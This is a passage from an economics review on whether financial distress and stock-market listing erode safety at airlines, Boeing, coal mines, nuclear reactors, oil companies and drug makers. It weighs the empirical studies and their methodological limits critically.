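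Distressed airlines also cut their fares, by about 28% in the example above. Phillips and Sertsios take this as evidence against a simple lack of cash as the explanation, because an airline doesn't need cash to lower its prices. The fare cuts fit better with Maksimovic and Titman's theory that firms near bankruptcy sacrifice future business for money now.

The size of these effects depends on a statistical assumption. Bad service can cause financial trouble as well as result from it, so Phillips and Sertsios relied on differences in the share of an airline's property that creditors could sell if it failed. Airlines with a larger share tend to borrow more and so run a higher risk of default. The method works only if this share doesn't affect service in any other way, which is debatable because an airline that owns more of its planes may also fly a different kind of fleet. Without this method,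 the estimated fall in fares was only 4.5%, and the effects on service were smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Baggage handling is also an imperfect proxy for safety. Phillips and Sertsios cite earlier research that found the two closely correlated across airlines, but an airline short of money may well neglect baggage handling, which nobody inspects, before it neglects engine maintenance.

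### Airlines close to their targets

Peter Madsen, a management professor at Brigham Young University (BYU), argued that earlier researchers had looked for a linear relationship between profit and safety when the relationship was curved. He studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and measured how far each one's profits were from a target based on its own recent performance. Accidents were most likely at airlines very close to the target, according to a summary by BYU. The likelihood of an accident was 7% lower for every 10% that profits were above or below the target. The 915 accidents ranged from fatal crashes to a plane struck by a baggage cart, and Madsen found the same pattern in 5,829 less serious incidents.

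The airlines furthest below their profit targets were not the most dangerous, as they should have been if a shortage of money were the cause. Madsen argues that an airline just short of its target can still reach it by postponing some training or maintenance. An airline far below would miss the target anyway, and one far above doesn't need to save. The temptation resembles the one in Stein's model, but it doesn't require a stock market, since the managers of a family-owned airline can also be anxious to match last year's profit. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously trades safety for profit, and thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach.

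A curve like this could explain some of the contradictions among the earlier studies. Higher profits would go with more accidents in a sample of airlines mostly below their targets, and with fewer in a sample mostly above them.

Failing airlines might also have fewer accidents than those near their targets because inspectors watch them more closely. But the FAA's attention to troubled airlines was patchy during the years Madsen studied. According to Groff, the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2005 that few FAA inspectors asked for financial data and that one airline's bankruptcy took six months to appear in the FAA's database.

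On December 19, 2005, a seaplane belonging to Chalk's Ocean Airways, a small Florida airline, lost its right wing shortly after take-off, and all 20 people aboard died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, blamed the airline for failing to find and properly repair cracks in the wing, and the FAA for failing to notice the poor maintenance. A Transportation Department analyst had already asked the FAA about flights the airline had cancelled for maintenance. Groff, an NTSB researcher, concludes that the FAA's own guidance called for closer surveillance because of the airline's finances and staff turnover, yet the FAA left its inspections unchanged.

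Inspectors have found financial data hard to use. The FAA once kept a list of "distressed carriers" but could not defend its ratings. Even maintenance spending is ambiguous, because it may rise when an airline becomes more careful or when its planes are deteriorating. Since 2006, the FAA has told inspectors in its guidance to look for warning signs such as postponed training, sales of aircraft or spare parts, and the loss of valuable suppliers.

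### Evidence from other countries

Newer research covers more of the world and mostly supports Rose's findings. According to Khadivar and colleagues, Fardnia and co-authors (2020) examined accidents from 1990 to 2009 and found significantly fewer at more profitable airlines. *Reducing airline accident risk and saving lives* (2024) found the same for 372 airlines in 70 countries between 1990 and 2016.

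Khadivar and colleagues also studied 372 airlines in 70 countries over those years, but examined their leadership. After accounting for profits, liquidity and maintenance spending, they found more accidents at airlines whose directors had fewer qualifications or sat on many other boards. They found fewer accidents at airlines whose chief executives had served longer, and at those based in countries with stronger law enforcement. These are correlations, and the link with long service might partly reflect that a serious accident can end a chief executive's career. Still, the results suggest that airlines with similar finances can differ in safety because of how their owners and directors supervise them.

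Unlike Rose's data, the international data lack flight counts for airlines in most countries, so Khadivar and colleagues used revenue to adjust for each airline's size. But revenue also depends on fares, so two airlines with the same revenue may make very different numbers of flights. The one with more take-offs and landings is exposed to more risk even if it is just as careful.

### What happened after deregulation?

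Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board limited price competition among American airlines. Accidents per million departures fell by 54% between the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after, according to Rose, although critics had feared that competition would reduce profits and force airlines to cut corners on safety. The accident rate had already been falling for decades, and it kept falling at about the same pace.

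The economists Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found that accidents beginning with equipment failures fell by 71% per departure at the established airlines, more than accidents as a whole. Such accidents should have become more common if airlines had neglected maintenance. Another economist, Mark Kennet, examined the maintenance histories of 42 jet engines at seven airlines. The airlines waited longer between repair shop visits after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down, so at least some of the maintenance that airlines cut had been unnecessary.

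New airlines had a worse record on fatal accidents than established ones. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death was one in 11.8 million flights on established airlines and one in 870,000 on a group of 19 new airlines. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, and each had a single fatal crash. Most researchers found that new airlines did no worse than established ones when accidents of all kinds were counted.

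Tighter safety rules may have offset some of the pressure of competition. In the late 1970s the FAA raised its requirements for pilots, training and maintenance at commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes. Their passenger death rate then fell by more than half.

Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, used a longer record and concluded that accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. Rose had already noticed that the rates for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above the long-run trend, but could not tell whether this was chance. A rise that began ten or more years after deregulation could have many causes, and the early figures do not support the claim that competition immediately made flying more dangerous.

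### Do investors punish airlines for crashes?

Shareholders have their own reason to want safe airlines if a crash costs them enough. Researchers test this with event studies, which measure how far a company's share price moves after an event. The studies Rose reviewed found small losses. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman examined 62 fatal accidents with passengers aboard between 1962 and 1985. The airline's shares fell an average of 1.3% on the first trading day and 1.5% after two days, or about $12 million in 1990 dollars.

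An airline's shares seem to fall more after a crash when the airline is to blame. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated 34 crashes caused by pilot error from 22 in which the airline was not at fault. After the pilot-error crashes, the shares fell by about 2.3% in two days, or $31 million. After the others, they fell about half as much. But Rose points out that the estimate for the second group was so imprecise that the true losses could have been the same in both groups.

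Higher insurance premiums accounted for about $10 million of the loss after a pilot-error crash. The rest may reflect lost customers, though passengers don't stay away for long. After a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, one in three travellers who would otherwise have booked a DC-10 flight avoided it during the first two weeks. By the eighth week, DC-10 bookings were within 10% of normal.

These losses are small compared with the harm. Even if each life is valued at only $1 million, a crash that kills 100 people does $100 million of harm, more than three times what shareholders lost after the average pilot-error crash. Investors may still care about safety when the share price falls only a little, because they know that even careful airlines crash occasionally and may learn little about an airline's maintenance from one accident. The price might fall much further if they learned that the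 airline had been skipping repairs, and fear of this could keep most airlines careful.

Aircraft makers have sometimes lost more. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people, its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, lost about 10% of its market value in four days. The shares fell another 10% when the FAA grounded every DC-10. After the Sioux City crash, the FAA did not ground the planes, and McDonnell Douglas shares moved with the market. Investors may therefore have feared regulatory action more than damage to the company's reputation.

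### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows a different kind of financial pressure, because the company had plenty of money. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not mentioned the software in the pilots' manuals.

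The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published the most detailed American inquiry in September 2020. They concluded that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, and had tried hard to cut costs and keep to its schedule. Their clearest example was a contract in which Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots who already flew the older 737 needed simulator training. Boeing therefore had a direct financial reason to present the new software as a minor change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

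William Lazonick, an economist who has long criticised share buybacks, blames pressure from the stock market. Boeing spent about $43 billion on its own shares between 2013 and early 2019. Lazonick and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç argued that Boeing could have used such money to design a new and safer plane instead of updating the 737, a model from the 1960s. The buybacks show that Boeing could have afforded more engineering and testing, but not that it refused to pay for a particular safety measure in order to fund them. Boeing decided to update the 737 in 2011, before those buybacks began, when a major customer was about to order Airbus planes. A privately held manufacturer would have faced the same competitor and might have signed the same contract with Southwest.

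Investigators found causes besides money. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and respond within seconds. The FAA had delegated much of the safety review to Boeing's employees and did not fully understand the software. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor and gaps in the airline's maintenance records.

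Whatever Boeing's motive, the savings badly hurt shareholders too, since the crashes and the grounding cost the company more than $20 billion. This fits Stein's account, in which managers damage their own company, better than the theory that a firm leaves outsiders to bear the harm. Investors did not see the danger in time either. Boeing's share price reached a record in March 2019, four months after the first crash and days before the second.

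Boeing's reforms after the crashes did not prevent another serious failure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not put four bolts back in. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month. In February an expert review that Congress had ordered after the crashes found that senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture. The NTSB later blamed Boeing for failing to adequately train, guide and oversee its factory workers. By October 2025 the FAA was satisfied enough with Boeing's progress to raise the limit to 42 planes a month and let the company certify some of its own planes again.

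Boeing is a single case, and there is no similar unlisted manufacturer to compare it with. The airline studies cover many companies, but nearly all of them test the effect of financial health rather than of being listed on the stock market. Phillips and Sertsios included only listed airlines, and Noronha and Singal included only airlines with rated bonds. Rose and Madsen each studied how an airline's accidents varied with its profits, but not with its ownership.

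## Are listed energy companies less safe than other owners?

Coal mines allow a more direct test of how listing affects safety than airlines do, because hundreds of American mines have moved between private and listed owners. Gilje and Wittry found that mines became less safe after coming under listed ownership. But safety at American nuclear reactors held steady or improved after their owners began to earn more from keeping them running. These findings are compatible because neglect soon stops a reactor, though not necessarily a mine, from making money.

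### Coal mines that passed to listed owners

The 2021 version of Gilje and Wittry's study covers 4,257 coal mines and 1,411 owners, 68 of which were listed at some point. Its records of deaths run from 1985 to 2018, and its records of safety violations start in 1993. Some mines came under listed ownership because their owner listed its shares, and others because a listed company bought them.

The regression includes a separate baseline for each mine, year, county, inspection office and owner, so a company that was equally careless before and after it listed doesn't count as evidence that listing reduces safety.

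Federal inspectors grade each violation by how likely it is to cause an accident. After further adjustments for factors such as size and union membership, the estimated changes under a listed owner were as follows.

| Measure | Change under a listed owner | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All violations | +26% | No |
| Violations unlikely to cause an accident | +57% | Yes |
| Violations reasonably likely to cause one | +20% | No |
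| Violations highly likely to cause one | −2% | No |
| Deaths per mine per year | +0.097 | Yes |
| Coal produced per hour worked | +13% | Yes |

Only the violations least likely to cause an accident clearly became more common, and that increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 121%. Gilje and Wittry conclude that listed owners take calculated risks and are not reckless. But an unlikely accident can still do great harm, and the differences were largest for violations that inspectors expected to have the most severe consequences.

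The estimate for deaths is one extra death per mine every ten years. That is surprisingly high, since the average mine under a listed owner had only 0.044 deaths a year, less than half of the estimated increase. The mines that changed hands may have been unusually large or dangerous, or a few accidents may have pushed the estimate up. The margin of error, from about 0.02 to 0.18 extra deaths a year, is wide enough to allow either explanation. But disasters alone don't explain the result, because the increase was still 0.059 when only accidents that killed a single miner were counted.

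The extra coal was worth about $3.2 million a year to the average mine, assuming wages and hours stayed the same. Gilje and Wittry compare this with what shareholders lose when a miner dies. Across 215 fatal accidents at listed companies, the company's shares fell by an average of 1.4%, or $31.6 million, relative to the market within ten trading days. At 0.097 extra deaths a year, the expected loss is $3.1 million, almost the same as the gain.

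Gilje and Wittry infer that listed firms add risk until adding more would no longer be profitable. The totals don't quite support this. A firm that stopped there would have profited from the earlier, cheaper risks, so its total gain should exceed its total loss. If the two are really equal, shareholders made no net gain from the added danger. The figures are too rough to settle the question.

### Why would listed owners accept more danger?

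Violations were about 70% higher under listed owners at the third of mines whose productivity rose most over their lifetimes, and no higher at the other mines. This fits the idea that listed owners were trading safety for output. However, the lifetime gains include the new owner's own effect on productivity, so the test partly groups mines by what happened after they changed hands.

Gilje and Wittry tested two reasons for making that trade. One is that shareholders can't easily judge managers. When coal prices fall, the owner of a family mine knows that low prices caused the poor profits, but scattered shareholders find it harder to tell bad luck from bad management. The manager of a listed company may therefore fear dismissal and push for more output.

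To test this, they separated years when the local coal price had fallen from years when it had risen. When prices fell, listed owners' mines had about 60% more violations and produced about 14% more coal per hour than they would have under private owners. When prices rose, neither measure showed a clear difference. Price changes from two years earlier had no such effect, which makes a coincidence less likely.

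This fits Stein's account of managers who cut spending that shareholders cannot see. But falling prices also leave a company with less cash, and the study doesn't adjust for the owners' debts. A listed company that had borrowed heavily might have neglected safety because it needed the money, regardless of what its shareholders thought of the manager.

The other reason is that private owners may live near their mines and care about the miners. At mines within 105 miles of the owner's headquarters, the violations least likely to cause an accident were 130% higher under listed owners, compared with 30% higher at mines further away. Productivity rose only at the nearby mines. But distance is a crude measure of whether an owner cares, and managers may still live near the mine after their company lists.

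Gilje and Wittry also looked at mines whose federal inspection office changed. They reasoned that an owner who cares about miners would behave the same however far away the inspector was. When the new office was at least 60 miles further away, the violations least likely to cause an accident rose by 54% at listed owners' mines relative to private ones. This evidence is weaker than it seems, partly because few mines changed offices. The study's coefficients also imply that greater distance raised these violations by about 21% under listed owners and lowered them by about 21% under private owners. About half of the gap therefore comes from improvement at private owners' mines, which the theory doesn't explain.

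Chen and Wittry propose a different explanation. Owners can control managers by watching them closely or by paying them for results. When a company lists and its shares spread among more owners, watching becomes harder, so the company relies more on bonuses, which encourage managers to push the mines too hard. When mines moved from private to listed ownership, excluding private equity deals, production rose by 11% and violations by 33%. The increases were largest at companies whose ownership became most spread out and at those that relied more on bonuses. They were smaller where the company had committed large shareholders or an independent board, where the miners had a union, or where enforcement was strict.

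In the mid-2010s, California and Norway ordered two large investors, the pension fund CalPERS and the manager of Norway's oil fund, to sell their shares in producers of thermal coal, which power stations burn. The orders did not cover metallurgical coal, which steelmakers use. Both investors were known for supervising managers. After they left, production intensity and violations rose at thermal coal companies but not at metallurgical ones. The thermal companies also raised the profit that managers had to reach to earn a bonus.

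No company had to change its listing for this to happen, so the test isolates the effect of losing watchful shareholders. The mines became less safe when two demanding investors left, which is evidence against the simple idea that demanding investors make mines dangerous. However, thermal coal producers were also losing customers to cheap natural gas in those years and might have pushed their mines harder anyway.

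The same emphasis on output preceded the worst recent American coal disaster. In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, owned by the listed company Massey Energy. According to Chen and Wittry, output per hour had risen dramatically over the previous two years, while the mine was cited for nearly 1,700 safety violations and fined more than $3 million. An independent investigation concluded that Massey had "placed the drive to produce above worker safety". Gilje and Wittry's results do not depend on this disaster, because they excluded joint ventures from their sample and the mine was classed as one in federal records.

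### Could the records be misleading?

Inspectors write the citations, so better record-keeping at listed companies can't explain the extra violations. Gilje and Wittry also got similar results when they divided the violations by the number of inspections. Reported injuries didn't rise significantly, though you would expect them to if listed owners had simply recorded more sprains and cuts.

Inspectors might still search a listed company's mine more thoroughly on each visit. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) found that regulators were more likely to make extra inspections at listed firms and imposed larger penalties on them. It also found fewer injuries at listed firms than at comparable private ones, which it attributed to closer attention from regulators and the media. Stricter inspections could explain some of the less dangerous violations recorded at coal mines, but not the deaths.

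Gilje and Wittry found no significant rise in violations or deaths during the two years before mines changed status, which suggests that listed companies were not simply buying mines that were already becoming more dangerous. Deaths rose in the year of the change. Most owners in the sample were never listed, so the regression could compare these mines with many whose status did not change.

The sample leaves out sole proprietors, partnerships and owners of a single mine, which include many of the smallest family businesses. In a separate comparison, sole proprietors and partnerships took fewer safety risks than private corporations and produced less coal per hour. This comparison adjusted for fewer factors, but its results are consistent with the main findings.

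In the abstract of their June 2022 revision, Gilje and Wittry still report that safety deteriorates under listed owners, but they no longer say "dramatically" and they give no figures. Wittry's CV, which has entries up to 2023, still lists the study as a working paper.

### What mine safety costs in lost coal

More accidents under listed owners would not alone prove that they underinvest in safety, because precautions take time that miners could spend digging coal. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, estimated how much output coal mines give up to become safer. Comparing mines makes this hard to measure, since a well-managed mine may be both safer and more productive than others. They therefore studied how mines responded when another mine in the same state had a disaster, meaning an accident that killed at least five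 people. After a nearby disaster, an accident has worse consequences for a mine, because the public is angry and courts may be less forgiving.

In the second year after a disaster, other mines in the state produced 11% less coal per hour. Their rate of fatal accidents fell by 80% and their rate of less severe accidents by 18%. Federal inspections did not increase, so mine operators seem to have chosen to be more careful. The number of managers in the state's coal industry rose by 41%, which suggests closer supervision.

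Gowrisankaran and colleagues then converted both sides into dollars per hour of work. They valued a life at $6.5 million, a typical figure from studies of the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

| | Dollars per hour worked |
|---|---|
| Value of fewer deaths | 1.69 |
| Value of fewer less severe accidents | 0.24 |
| Total benefit | 1.93 |
| Cost of replacing the lost output | 4.84 |

On these assumptions, the extra safety cost 2.5 times what it was worth. It would have broken even only if each life were valued at about $18 million. The estimate relies on a few disasters, and mines may overreact in the years after one.

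A study of penalties suggests the same conclusion. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (Li, 2022) found that injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6% after coal mines received a "flagrant" violation, which carries a fine of up to $220,000. The lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries.

At $6.5 million a life, the 0.097 extra deaths a year that Gilje and Wittry attribute to listed owners would be valued at about $630,000, much less than the $3.2 million of extra coal. This comparison favours the listed owners because it leaves out injuries, lung disease and any added cost of producing the coal. Many people would also object to trading miners' lives for coal at any such price. Still, the coal studies provide weaker evidence that listed owners spend too little on safety, in the economist's sense, than that they accept more danger.

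### Nuclear reactors sold by regulated utilities

Until the late 1990s, utilities with regulated prices owned all American power reactors. Their prices covered operating costs and a return on investment, so a utility lost little when a reactor was out of service. The utility ran more expensive plants instead, and its customers paid the difference.

Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition. Between 1999 and 2007, 48 of the country's 103 reactors went to independent producers that sold electricity at market prices, according to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011). These producers lose a lot of money when a reactor stops. A typical two-reactor plant sells about $120,000 of electricity an hour and uses only about $14,000 of fuel, and it must pay its staff whether or not the reactors are running. Running for 85% of the year instead of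 80% brings in an extra $52 million.

Some policymakers feared that the reactors' new owners would ignore safety to increase profits. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with difference-in-differences, comparing the sold reactors with those that stayed with regulated utilities. Unplanned shutdowns and similar events, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The individual estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but Hausman got similar results with several versions of the method.

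The sold reactors' output rose at the same time, by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year in total, according to Hausman's summary of Davis and Wolfram's findings. More hours of operation could have meant more chances for something to go wrong, so even unchanged safety would have been a good result.

It may be fairer to say that safety held steady after the sales. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems with the data and methods in earlier research on unplanned shutdowns. The estimated effect of the sales became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Their criticism does not extend to the other three measures. Neither study found that the sales made reactors less safe.

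The reactor sales provide little evidence about the effect of listing, because in many of them both the buyer and the seller were listed. Entergy, for example, bought the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts from Boston Edison in 1999, and shares in both Entergy and Boston Edison's parent traded on the New York Stock Exchange. The utilities that sold reactors also sought profit, but their profit depended little on how well a reactor ran. Hausman's study therefore tests what happens when profit starts to depend more on running a plant well.

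The sales also consolidated ownership. The buyers often owned many reactors, while most utilities had owned only one or two, so the new owners may have had more expertise. Davis and Wolfram found that this consolidation explained very little of the rise in output, but it could matter more for safety.

### Oil producers, small and large

Shavell's judgment-proof problem should be worst at small oil producers, because many of them could not pay to clean up after a blowout or plug their old wells. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond or a similar guarantee. The company that issues a bond has to pay if the producer doesn't, so it has a reason to charge risky producers more or turn them away.

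The economist Judson Boomhower used this change to test whether producers had been careless because they could escape their debts through bankruptcy. According to Gowrisankaran and colleagues, his 2014 draft found that the requirement reduced both production and blowouts, mainly because some producers left the business. The published version, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), reports that the environmental record of small firms improved while most large firms were unaffected. The judgment-proof theory predicts this pattern. Small Texas producers are mostly privately held, so in this case the weak incentives were mainly among private companies.

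BP had plenty of assets as one of the world's largest listed oil companies, but in March 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. Chen and Wittry quote the federal Chemical Safety Board's 2007 conclusion that "production pressures from BP Group executive managers" had impaired safety at the refinery. The board also blamed cost-cutting. In 1999, soon after acquiring Texas City by merging with Amoco, BP had ordered its refineries to cut their fixed costs by 25%. The refinery's low rate of personal injuries had reassured managers, but it was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

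In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded over a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and spilling millions of barrels of oil. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that many of the decisions that made a blowout more likely also saved time and money for BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. The commission did not determine whether the companies made those decisions for that purpose. Its chief counsel said the investigators had found no one who consciously chose money over safety.

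Both inquiries described pressure from inside the company, but neither traced it to shareholders. Amoco, Halliburton and Transocean were also listed, so these cases include no privately owned company to compare with BP. If BP's managers were trying to please investors, they failed, because the Deepwater Horizon disaster cost the company more than $60 billion. As at Boeing, this fits Stein's theory better than Shavell's.

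### When does an unsafe plant lose money?

Profit can protect safety when a precaution increases the time a plant spends running, and endanger it when the precaution reduces that time. Suppose a precaution stops production for *t* hours now and prevents an average of *T* hours of stoppage later. Each hour of production earns *m* dollars, and the precaution also saves an average of *L* dollars in compensation, fines and repairs. Leaving aside the price of the precaution itself, the owner gains

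*m(T − t) + L*

As production becomes more profitable, the precaution becomes more attractive if *T* is larger than *t* and less attractive if *T* is smaller.

Suppose a 10-hour repair at a nuclear plant removes a 2% chance of a 60-day shutdown. The repair saves an average of 29 hours of downtime, so the owner gains a net 19 hours of production, worth about $2 million at $106,000 an hour. Now suppose a two-hour roof check at a coal mine removes a 0.1% chance of a 30-day closure, which saves an average of only 43 minutes. If the mine earns $5,000 an hour, the owner loses about $6,400 by doing the check, unless it is expected to save more than that in compensation and fines. If a higher coal price doubles the mine's hourly earnings, that loss doubles too.

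Under price regulation, a utility's *m* was close to zero, so it gained little from avoiding a shutdown. The sales raised *m* in an industry where *T* was often larger than *t*. In coal mining, Chen and Wittry note that safety maintenance often requires a mine to stop all production, so a manager with a production bonus has a reason to delay it.

American metal mines also seem to follow the coal pattern. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found that injury rates and breaches of safety rules increased substantially when metal prices rose. When mines received extra cash but the value of their output stayed the same, injuries fell. A shortage of money and a strong incentive to produce can therefore both make a mine more dangerous, and a boom eases the shortage but strengthens the incentive.

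This is compatible with the coal study, in which listed owners looked worst when prices fell, because Gilje and Wittry measured the gap between listed and private owners, not the overall level of danger. Private owners may slow down when coal is cheap and a lost hour costs little, while managers of listed companies keep up the pace to protect their reported profits. Neither study tested that explanation directly.

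Regulation also affects *T* and *L*. Hausman argues that competition improved reactor safety only because a strict regulator could close an unsafe plant, so poor maintenance could lose the owner income. Coal mines faced weaker penalties. In Gilje and Wittry's data, median fines were only $2,300 a year.

Even with a strict regulator, the prospect of losing income does little to prevent the worst accidents. Hausman's data contain no nuclear catastrophe, and an owner's liability for one is limited, so *L* leaves out most of the gain from preventing it. The incentive also weakens near the end of a plant's life, because an owner who expects to close a reactor soon has little future income to protect. Hausman warns that such an owner might skip repairs.

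## Do investors' demands make drug companies less careful?

Investors' demands may make some drug companies less careful, but the evidence is indirect. No published study seems to have compared listed, family-owned and venture-backed drug companies on how they run trials, how they fare in factory inspections or how often their drugs harm patients. Studies of related questions have found that serious recalls are more common at listed companies whose chief executives get much of their pay in stock options, and among drug makers facing strong price competition. But companies report their trial results more reliably than universities do.

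### Where a drug company can cut corners

A drug company's first opportunity to be less careful comes in the human trials. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) reports that about 90% of the drugs that enter these trials never reach the market, and that the trials typically take five to ten years. The company usually designs the trials of its own drug, so it can enrol patients who are healthier than those who will later take the drug, or stop counting side effects too early. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, can block a trial that looks too dangerous, and an ethics committee must approve the plan.

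Next, the company decides whether the results justify applying for FDA approval. A company with only one promising drug has a strong reason to apply even if the evidence is weak. The application can be 100,000 pages long and must include the results of all earlier trials and explain how the company will make the drug. The FDA approves about 60% of applications. It also sets the dose, the approved uses and the warnings, so a careless review can hurt patients even if the drug deserves approval.

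Manufacturing is harder to supervise. Federal rules require drug makers to train their workers, for example, but managers decide how thoroughly, according to *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018). The FDA inspects factories but doesn't test the drugs, according to a researcher quoted in Duke Fuqua's *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections of Foreign Drug Manufacturers*. It also fell far behind on inspections during the pandemic. In September 2024, 42% of registered drug factories had gone years without one (USC Schaeffer Center, 2025). RAPS reports that a study led by the Duke economist Emily Cuddy found that foreign factories follow the rules less closely the longer they go without an inspection.

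Once a drug is on sale, far more people take it than took part in the trials, and rarer side effects appear. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report them to the FDA. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Black Box Warnings* explains that a company must add a warning to the label as soon as there is plausible evidence of a serious risk, even without proof that the drug is the cause. The strongest kind is a boxed warning, which has a black border. If a product is defective, The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up* notes that the company nearly always decides whether to recall it. Managers must therefore judge the danger of a product that may be earning their company a lot of money.

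### Do companies hide more trial results than universities?

Companies report trial results on time more often than universities and hospitals do, though we would expect the reverse if the profit motive made researchers secretive. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, within a year of the trial's end. In a 2020 paper in *The Lancet*, Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre checked 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results for 64% of the trials, and had done so on time for only 41%. The odds of reporting on time were about three times higher for companies than for sponsors outside industry and the federal government.

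Newer studies have found similar gaps. In one class of diabetes drugs, 46% of industry-funded trials had posted results, compared with 11% of other trials, according to *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*. *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia* reports that 48% of completed industry trials had posted results, compared with 4% of others.

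These gaps could exist even if companies are no more honest, because many university trials fall outside the rules. *Index of the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine industry clinical study programmes* notes that researchers outside industry are exempt from several reporting requirements unless their results support an application to sell a drug. In the diabetes study, sponsors posted results for 88% of the 124 trials that the law covered, so legal obligation seems to matter a great deal. Administrative experience matters too, since a hospital that runs two trials may employ nobody to file the results. In DeVito and colleagues' data, the odds of reporting on time were almost 12 times as high for sponsors with many trials as for small sponsors.

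*Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* found that companies posted more results on the registry than other sponsors, sometimes when they didn't have to. But it cites earlier research in which companies were often worse at publishing results in journals, where doctors are more likely to see them. Reporting results on time also doesn't show that a trial was well designed.

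Drug companies also differ widely from one another. Of the 50 biggest by sales in 2015, 30 belonged to one or both of the main European and American trade associations. Of those 30, 26 publicly promised to disclose trial data, while none of the 20 non-members did, according to *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* (Baronikova, Purvis and colleagues, 2019). Several of the researchers worked for a drug company, and a promise on a website is weaker evidence than a posted trial result.

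### Stock options and product recalls

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose a chief executive holds options on a million shares at $50, today's price. Cutting back on quality checks is equally likely to raise the price to $60 or, if a defect comes to light, lower it to $30. Shareholders would lose $5 a share on average. But the chief executive would make $10 million if the price rose and nothing if it fell, an average gain of $5 million.

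Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak of the University of Notre Dame tested whether such pay leads to unsafe products. They studied 386 chief executives of listed companies that the FDA regulates, from 2004 to 2011. The companies made food, drink and personal care products as well as drugs and medical devices, according to Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*. For each chief executive, the researchers took the two-year average of the share of pay that came as options, then examined the company's recalls in the following year. They counted only recalls of products that could harm someone. Companies that gave their chief executives a larger share of pay as options were more likely to have a recall, and had more recalls.

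The link between options and recalls was weaker for long-serving chief executives, and founders were "more or less immune", as Adam Wowak put it in Gilroy (2015), *Throwing caution to the wind*. Founders may care more about protecting the company than about a large payout. This fits the theory that hired managers respond more strongly to the incentives investors give them. The study doesn't prove that options cause recalls, because boards may grant more options at companies launching many new products, and new products could have more defects. Every company in the sample was listed, so the study also can't show whether private companies do better.

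Many boards have since replaced options with restricted shares, which executives receive only after several years or after meeting targets. Unlike an option holder, an executive with shares loses money when the price falls. That should make executives more careful to prevent defects, but it may also make them slower to admit them. *CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* examined 2,144 medical device recalls at 50 listed companies between 2002 and 2015. Companies whose chief executives owned larger stakes took longer to recall faulty devices, especially the most dangerous ones. The delays also hurt shareholders, because share prices fell further after a slow recall. Like the managers in Stein's model, these executives may have protected the share price in the short term in a way that harmed the company later.

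### Price competition and quality that nobody can see

When a drug loses patent protection, other companies can sell generic copies. Since 1984, generic makers in the United States have only had to show that their version is equivalent to the original, without repeating the large clinical trials. The copies compete mainly on price. *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) used the FDA's list of approved drugs to measure how much competition each company faced, and compared this with 939 recalls at 64 companies from 2002 to 2014.

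Companies that faced more competition had more recalls for manufacturing faults that could injure or kill patients, but fewer for minor problems such as small labelling errors. If competition simply lowered quality, both kinds should have increased. Ball and colleagues argue that managers have little choice about recalling a dangerous drug but can often ignore a trivial fault, and that competition makes them more inclined to ignore it. Counting all recalls together could therefore hide the effect of competition on safety.

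Ball (2025) argued in testimony to the US Senate that this cost-cutting is economically rational because almost nobody who buys a generic drug can tell whether it is well made. Two companies can get the same price for the same tablet even if only one has skilled workers and well-maintained equipment. Shavell's theory also predicts such cost-cutting, because customers can only punish carelessness they know about.

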